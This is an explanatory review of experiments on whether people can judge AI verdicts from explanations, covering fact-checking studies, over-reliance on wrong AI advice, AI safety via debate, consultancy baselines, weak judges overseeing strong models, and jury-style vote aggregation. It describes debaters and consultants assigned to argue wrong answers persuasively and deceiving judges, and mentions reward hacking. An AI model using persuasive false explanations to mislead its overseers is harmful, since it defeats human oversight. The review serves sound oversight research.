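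A break-even point near 50% also means that people were not sorting good explanations from bad ones. The claim-only groups never saw ED2D's verdict, but their judgments matched it 65.5% of the time when it was right and 35.8% when it was wrong, a difference of 30 points. Among people who saw the verdict and the debate, agreement rose to 80.8% and 53.0%, a difference of 28 points. The increase was similar in both cases, so people got no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations helped because ED2D was more accurate than the participants, and a system that was usually wrong would have made their judgments worse.

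The second hundred participants each saw twenty verdicts in a row that were all wrong, whereas ordinary users see a mix of right and wrong ones. This might have made the participants suspicious, in which case the figures understate the harm.

Adding the Snopes explanation offset much of the effect of ED2D's wrong verdicts. When ED2D was wrong about a false claim, the addition raised people's accuracy from 42.0% to 68.0%, higher than with the claim alone. But people who saw only the Snopes explanation reached 81.2%, so ED2D's wrong verdict still lowered accuracy by 13 points even when people also saw a correct professional explanation. On true claims, it lowered accuracy by about seven points.

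For Snopes, adding ED2D brings a small gain when the system is right (2.4 points on false claims and 3.6 on true ones) and a larger loss when it is wrong. The system would have to be right on about 85% of false claims and 67% of true ones to be worth adding. At ED2D's actual accuracy, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

One result suggests that correct explanations have a more lasting benefit. Some participants from the first hundred afterwards judged ten new claims without help. Those who had seen ED2D's correct explanations scored 75.9%, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims. Han and colleagues did not repeat this test with the people who had seen wrong explanations, so it's not known whether those explanations made people worse at judging new claims.

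### Separating the explanation from the verdict

The ED2D study had no group that saw the verdict without the debate, so the verdict alone could have produced most of the shift. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues included such a group in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, alone or with an explanation in a neutral or more persuasive style.

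People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone, but no kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This agrees with the pattern in the ED2D study, and here the explanation itself was responsible for the increase.

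In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that an AI's explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Twenty-seven master's students worked on visual puzzles in which they had to pick the missing panel of a grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, and they could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

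A follow-up with 100 students compared different kinds of help on puzzles where the AI was right six times out of ten. Cohen and colleagues measured "error recovery", the share of wrong AI answers that a participant replaced with the correct one. This is a stricter standard than rejecting the AI's answer, since each puzzle had eight options. Error recovery was 16.2% with a written explanation and 37.5% when the AI showed a probability for each option.

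In the August 2026 revision of the paper, the overall difference in recovery between the groups is not significant (p = .055). Each group had 20 people with four wrong answers each, so the two percentages stand for 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The groups also differed in more than the kind of help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialised vision model supplied the probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues selected the puzzles separately for each group to get the same number of AI errors. The result is only weak evidence that written explanations hide errors in visual puzzles.

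### When explanations did help

The same researchers got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of them.

| Help from the AI | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
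| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When students saw the AI's explanations, they followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was above the 60% they would have got by always following the AI, a rare result in this literature. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

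Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in error recovery, but they print the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Judging by the raw counts, the effect still appears real. Students corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers with the explanations and 22 of 80 with the answer alone, a gain of 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 if the judgments are independent.

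Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked here because verbal reasoning suits a verbal task, whereas readers of a puzzle explanation have to translate words back into shapes. But they note that the model and the quality of the explanations changed along with the task, so their experiments can't isolate the cause.

Two other features of the LSAT study seem to matter. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage, which isn't possible with a claim about an oil spill. The prompt also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about *every* answer option, not just the one it chose. Students who saw this material had points for and against the alternatives, a little like the two-sided explanations in the exam-problem experiment. If these features matter, the LSAT result is evidence for explanations that help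 people do the checking themselves, but we can learn little from it about cases where people have nothing to check against.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

In many of these situations, people's own prior beliefs protect them from a wrong verdict. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students whose answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Confidence makes people harder to mislead, but it doesn't make them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, because confident people also resist correct advice.

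*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants were just as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. When participants were unsure of their own answer, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded them 61% of the time. This rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were very confident beforehand and also received feedback that the model kept getting things wrong.

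Professional knowledge only partly protects people from accepting a model's wrong verdicts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when a model gave them wrong advice.

A person who can't check a verdict could also decline to judge it. The annotators in the 2020 fact-checking experiment often declined to judge, but they hadn't seen a verdict, and people may stop declining once they see one.

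*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got these questions wrong. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to answer.

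People declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 8% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a verdict does in a shown-verdict test. The results in that experiment for people with no money at stake were as follows.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI's answer on screen | 1% | 7% | 92% |

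Given the fall from 27% to 7%, some people who would have answered correctly on their own must have given up their answer for the AI's. They were probably also more confident, since average confidence in an earlier experiment was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Financial incentives helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, people who saw the AI's answer declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right. On average, they would still have lost about 39 cents over six questions, while declining all six would have lost them nothing.

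The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, and participants saw only one unusual kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The AI also gave brief answers without arguments for them. Those answers were enough to make participants almost stop saying "I don't know", and no participant saw an explanation that might have given them a reason to doubt the answer.

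## Does it help when two models argue opposite sides?

In a debate, a second model is meant to give the judge reasons to doubt the first. This seems to help, because people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser who is wrong half the time. But the largest gains come from experiments in which the debaters could show the judge genuine quotes from a text the judge couldn't read, and the evidence that argument alone helps is much weaker.

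### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It has four steps:

1. Two models see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
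4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each model learns to say whatever wins.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known about the passport problem, but now only has to settle that point, instead of comparing everything about the two places.

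The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states the total for the whole range and for the lower half. If her total is wrong, she must also be wrong about at least one of the halves. Bob says which one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. Eventually they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n rounds.

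Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited computing time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, if both debaters played perfectly. They offer this as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with human judges.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two programs debated which handwritten digit a hidden image showed, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they revealed six pixels between them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the second program had to name its false digit at the start. When that program could change its answer during the debate, accuracy was only 74.4%.

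The debaters could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't invent any. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge cannot be a lie. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. The oil-spill claim raises the same difficulty. If one model says two huge blowouts happened in 1970 and the other denies it, a judge without sources has little basis for choosing between them.

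### One adviser as the comparison

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, as in the COVID-19 study, the judge can question a single adviser, whose assigned answer is right half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training models on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones.

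Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. In a debate, the judge has to choose between two sides, and one of them always argues for the right answer. A person who asks a chatbot a question doesn't have to choose between sides and may not see an argument for the right answer, but an ordinary chatbot is right more than half the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without being better than the way people already use AI.

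### Short arguments about a story the judge could skim

The first experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the text. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All of them could open the text, but at about 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time.

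For about half the questions, the wrong answer had both fooled hurried readers and struck careful readers as the most tempting alternative. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% of the time when they also had the snippets. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement (71.7%). Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if the argument for it was longer or came with more snippets. Nearly a quarter of those who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

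The writers in this experiment did not respond to each other, which might explain the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also selected the 16 best judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them decline to answer. Judges who saw only the story and the snippets were right 74.8% of the time and wrong about 17%. With the arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. The counter-arguments left these figures almost unchanged, at 72.2% and 20.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

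In both experiments, judges saw the arguments alongside the story and a selection of relevant snippets. Parrish and colleagues were therefore testing how much arguments help someone who already has good evidence. A benefit is harder to show under those conditions, and debate might help more when the judge starts with no evidence.

### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues used similar questions but never let the judge read the story. The debaters could read all of it and quote short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Continuing slightly lowered the judge's score. Before the debates, judges nearly always put the chances close to 50–50.

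*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models instead of people to make the arguments. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model selected the most persuasive. The debates had three rounds, and both procedures had the same overall word limit. Twenty-one people made 953 judgments about 47 questions.

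| Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% | near 50% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% | near 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, selected for persuasiveness (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The ten-point difference in the first row is uncertain. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, and Michael and colleagues collected most of the consultancies later, with a somewhat different group of people. Khan and colleagues' result is stronger (p = 0.001 when judges only read a transcript), although their 60% for unaided judges comes from a separate set of 24 questions. They also found that letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

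GPT-4's 2023 result probably reflects how poorly GPT-4 argued for wrong answers, since an opponent can't add much when false arguments are already easy to catch. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges still found the right one 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

### Two cases or a real exchange?

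Some of debate's advantage may come simply from reading two cases instead of one. Suppose, as in the model behind d′, that each case leaves the judge with an impression of how sound it is. A consultancy judge has to decide whether a single impression is strong enough. A debate judge can compare two, and if they are independent, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. In the human consultancies, judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a predicted accuracy of 84% for someone who reads both cases, the same as in the actual debates.

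The exact match is partly luck, since the samples are small and consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater. But a gain of ten points doesn't require the debaters to refute each other.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this more directly, with a model as the judge. In one condition, the judge read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never responded to each other. On easier questions, the judge's accuracy was 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Reading both sides accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones.

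### How much rests on the quotes

Verified quotes give the judge evidence beyond the debaters' arguments. A debater can still pick a misleading excerpt, but the judge knows the words are in the story. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

Khan and colleagues also tried removing either the quotes or the arguments, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, because the one with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, and less accurate when arguments were added. Parrish and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction with people. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues tested people with quotes alone, so nobody knows how much of the 84% or 88% came from the arguing.

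The judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helps mainly by providing evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong judgments in consultancy, the judge had failed to get a crucial quote from a consultant who was avoiding it. In a debate, the opponent can supply that quote. The most common cause of wrong judgments in debate (67%) was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes.

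Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story, and a judge who hasn't read the real one couldn't tell. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that people can verify an answer from explanations alone, even when they get an explanation from each side.

### Claims about COVID-19

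The study by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Its GPT-4o advisers had no hidden story to quote from. Judges relied on what the advisers told them about 121 claims, including references to sources the researchers had supplied. Judges could ask questions during three rounds of debate or consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges: 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Before and after each session, judges said whether the specific claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

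| Judges' general beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues say that debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, with accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. But compared with their initial accuracy, mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. The gap between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics somewhat more accurate.

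The mainstream judges, too, went from a wrong answer to a right one about as often in debates as in consultancies, in about 15% of sessions. But they went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. So the opponent helped these judges resist persuasive errors, which a single explanation seems to help with least.

Whether debate beats a single adviser still depends on how often the adviser is right. Judges chose the right answer in about 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for it and 37% of those where the adviser argued against it. If those rates had stayed the same with a better adviser, judges would have been more accurate than they were with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. For the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, the break-even point is about 86%.

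A single good adviser can therefore produce higher overall accuracy than a debate, even if judges miss far more of the adviser's errors. Judges accepted the wrong side in 30% of the COVID-19 debates and in 63% of the consultancies where the consultant was wrong. For someone trying to catch a model's mistakes, these error rates matter more than overall accuracy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also found an advantage for debate on little-known topics in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and did not improve after consultancy.

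### When the judge has the same information

Debaters in most of these experiments knew something that the judge didn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this matters, using nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and the same or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. A judge answering the question alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

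When only the debaters could read the source article, most judges did better with a debate than alone. They did better still if they could read the article themselves. On questions in mathematics, science and logic, where the debaters had no source hidden from the judges, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with a debate than alone.

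Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary use. The model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When it argued alone, it was about as convincing when wrong as when right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also a few more of the right ones. Because most choices were right, debate generally didn't improve overall accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the questions with a hidden article. This trade-off is expected from the arithmetic for the COVID-19 study.

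In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate can help a judge that is less skilled than the debaters, even when no information is hidden from it. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model that could see the full problem then judged the answer. In the control, a single model defended the answer it had chosen, so no model was assigned a false answer to defend.

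| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last column is in points of macro F1, which here averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts every answer does badly. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, the judge did better without a critic, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points.

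In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. A critic that classifies answers no better than the judge has no useful information to give it, however well it argues.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one success and one failure. In the successful case, a program was supposed to build a tree of n connected points with a given total of subtree sizes. (A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it.) The program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge first accepted the program after running through the sample cases. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried three points with a total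 of three. The program's check allows that total even though the minimum for three points is five, so the judge rejected the program.

In the failed case, the critic correctly said that another program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the program, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. When this judge reached correct verdicts, it did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, so it seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself.

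Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The judges could also see the program and the problem, just as the students could see the LSAT questions, so they could confirm a flaw the critic pointed out. If the claim were about a past event, the critic might point out the right flaw and the judge still couldn't confirm it.

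Later rounds added almost nothing. In cases where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening message gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. An extra turn may matter more when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests this for debaters in training.

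### Is the truth easier to argue for?

Debate would be dangerous if true answers were harder to defend than false ones. This could happen because the truth can be complicated or contradict what the judge already believes, while a dishonest debater can invent something simpler. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines which debates are safe from this problem. When it is easy to establish who won, as with the solution to a system of equations, the most convincing answer is also the most accurate one, but this is not guaranteed in other debates.

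Debaters in these experiments mostly did better when they argued for the right answer. When a judge chooses between two answers, accuracy above 50% means the debater with the right answer won more often than not. Parrish and colleagues expected wrong answers to be harder to defend, so they paid writers 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had argued for and 10 cents for a right one. In the follow-up, reviewers rated the arguments for right answers as better. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the right answer, but no clear sign that it grows.

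This may not hold more widely. Every careful reader of the story had answered the hard reading questions correctly, so the text clearly supported the right answers. The models had also had training that encourages honesty, which may have handicapped those defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues saw them concede when they had the wrong side. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human debaters had no such training and the honest side still won 84% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found that selecting consultants' arguments for persuasiveness helped the wrong side more than the right one, so the honest side's advantage may depend on having an opponent. In some of the panels that Carro and colleagues studied, wrong positions seemed more persuasive than right ones.

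A judge's existing beliefs may be the greatest obstacle. In each of the COVID-19 debates, one debater argued for the right answer throughout. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 61.5% of the time if they had little confidence in their initial answer, but only 33.3% of the time if they were strongly confident. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy.

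## How should the votes of several judges be combined?

A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time and they make different mistakes. Both conditions are doubtful when everyone reads the same explanation, because a misleading argument can lead most readers to the same wrong answer. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, voting seems to have added about four points to people's accuracy.

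### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose three judges choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three judges are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to pick the judge who is wrong, and each has probability p²(1 − p). So

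majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (0.432). But if each is right only 41.3% of the time, as one group of Carro and colleagues' judges were before they read a debate, the majority is right just 37.1% of the time.

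For five judges, the same counting gives p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)², and seven judges work the same way.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.3% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| 57.6% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |

With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Small panels gain much less, and they gain least when each judge's accuracy is close to 50%, as people's often is when they judge explanations.

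Most judges can also be wrong on one type of question even when their average accuracy is above 50%. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who heard a single adviser accepted about 84% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones. If three such judges voted independently, the majority would accept 93% of the right answers and 69% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise from about 60% to 62%, but the panel would miss more of the adviser's errors than a single judge does.

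### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each answer ten questions and each gets six right. The majority's score depends on how their mistakes overlap.

| Pattern of mistakes | Majority right |
|---|---|
| All three are wrong on the same four questions | 6 of 10 |
| All three are wrong on one question, and one judge is wrong on each of the other nine | 9 of 10 |
| Two judges are wrong on each of six questions, and nobody is wrong on the other four | 4 of 10 |

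In the first row, the second and third judges add nothing. In the last row, the vote is less accurate than any single judge, even though the correlation between any two judges' mistakes is only about 0.17 (assuming each pair shares two mistakes). If the same correlation arose because the judges all reacted identically to one question in six and independently to the rest, the majority would be right 64% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point that majority accuracy can vary widely between patterns of dependence with the same pairwise correlations.

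Judges can make correlated mistakes even when they are kept apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still share evidence, concepts and distractions, which usually produce positive correlations.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what happens when the shared cause is the evidence itself. Their model has two steps:

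1. The evidence points to the truth with some probability, and otherwise it misleads even an ideal reader.
2. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as the ideal reader would, independently of the other jurors.

Adding jurors reduces mistakes in the second step but not in the first. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

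Suppose an explanation has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, and each judge has a 75% chance of reading it as an ideal reader would. A judge is right either by correctly reading a good explanation or by misreading a bad one, so each judge's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. The table compares these judges with independent judges of the same accuracy.

| Number of judges | Independent judges | Judges who share an explanation |
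|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.8% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 67.2% |
| 101 | about 98% | 70% |

With three judges, sharing an explanation lowers the accuracy of the combined vote by only one percentage point. With 101 judges, it lowers accuracy by about 28 points, and no number of judges would raise it above 70%. Even if a million judges all agreed, there would still be a 30% chance that they were wrong, assuming the two answers were equally likely to begin with.

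This model fits people who see only an explanation quite well, because the explanation is nearly all the evidence they have. A large panel can establish which verdict the explanation supports, but its verdict will still be wrong if the explanation is persuasive and false. Judges also bring their own knowledge, and a judge who knows the topic has evidence that the others lack. A panel whose members know different things could therefore do better than the limit in the example.

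### How correlated are real judges?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

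To express such a correlation as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar models someone added, the total could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, and for the reason given above it doesn't fix the majority's accuracy.

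Copies of one model are even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of copies of the same Qwen3 model, so three copies would count for barely more than one vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models judged whether answers were correct, the best three-model jury scored 89.61% and the best single model 89.55%.

People's judgments seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the gold label in these datasets was the answer most of 100 human annotators chose. A mistake that most people made would have been counted as correct, so the estimate misses the errors that matter most here. The annotators also weren't reading arguments written to persuade them.

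### What a majority label leaves out

Researchers often reduce several votes to one label, which hides how close the vote was. If independent judges are each right with probability p, and the winning side is ahead by d votes, then

chance that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

Three judges who are each right 60% of the time are unanimous on 28% of questions, and the unanimous answer is right 77% of the time. On the other 72% they split two to one, and the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as one judge alone. Majority voting therefore raises overall accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, and all of the improvement comes from the unanimous votes.

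*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Someone who sees only the winning label would trust the close vote too much.

The margin of the vote is still informative when judges share mistakes, though less so. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the rest. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all nine would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

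A majority label also omits how sure the judges were and whether any of them said the explanation gave too little information. Three people who are all guessing can produce the same label as three experts. When researchers compare the majority label with a model's verdict, the comparison lacks this information too.

### Weighting votes by confidence

One way to keep some of this information is to ask each judge for a confidence rating and add up the ratings for each answer. Suppose two judges vote "true" with confidence of 40 and 45 out of 100, and a third votes "false" with 95. The majority verdict is "true", but the weighted verdict is "false", because 95 is more than the combined 85. In a panel of three, weighting changes the result only if the dissenter is more confident than the other two combined.

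Khan and colleagues applied several such rules to the verdicts of people who had judged debates about stories they couldn't read. The best rules added up the judges' confidence ratings, or the squares of those ratings, and raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Condorcet's formula predicts a large gain for judges that good. With a simple majority, three independent judges who were each right 88% of the time would be right 96% of the time.

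Weighting votes by confidence only helps if confident judges are right more often. If everyone's accuracy were known and their mistakes were independent, the best weight for a judge would be log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy, so one judge who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five who are right 60% of the time. Self-reported confidence is a crude substitute for known accuracy, and it can rise for bad reasons. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people became much more confident after seeing AI answers that were nearly always wrong.

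### Estimating each judge's reliability

If the same judges answer many questions, researchers can estimate how reliable each one is, even without gold labels. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos by how bored or engaged the viewers looked, describes it as a loop:

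1. Use the judges' votes to estimate the right label for each item.
2. Compare each judge's votes with those labels to estimate that judge's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

The method estimates each judge's error rate separately for each possible true label. When judges accept or reject a model's verdicts, this amounts to estimating their hit rates and false-alarm rates. The method can therefore allow for a judge who accepts almost everything, which a simple majority vote can't.

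Suppose that half of the verdicts are right and the method has estimated these rates:

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Vote on a new verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | Reject |
| B | 70% | 40% | Accept |
| C | 95% | 90% | Accept |

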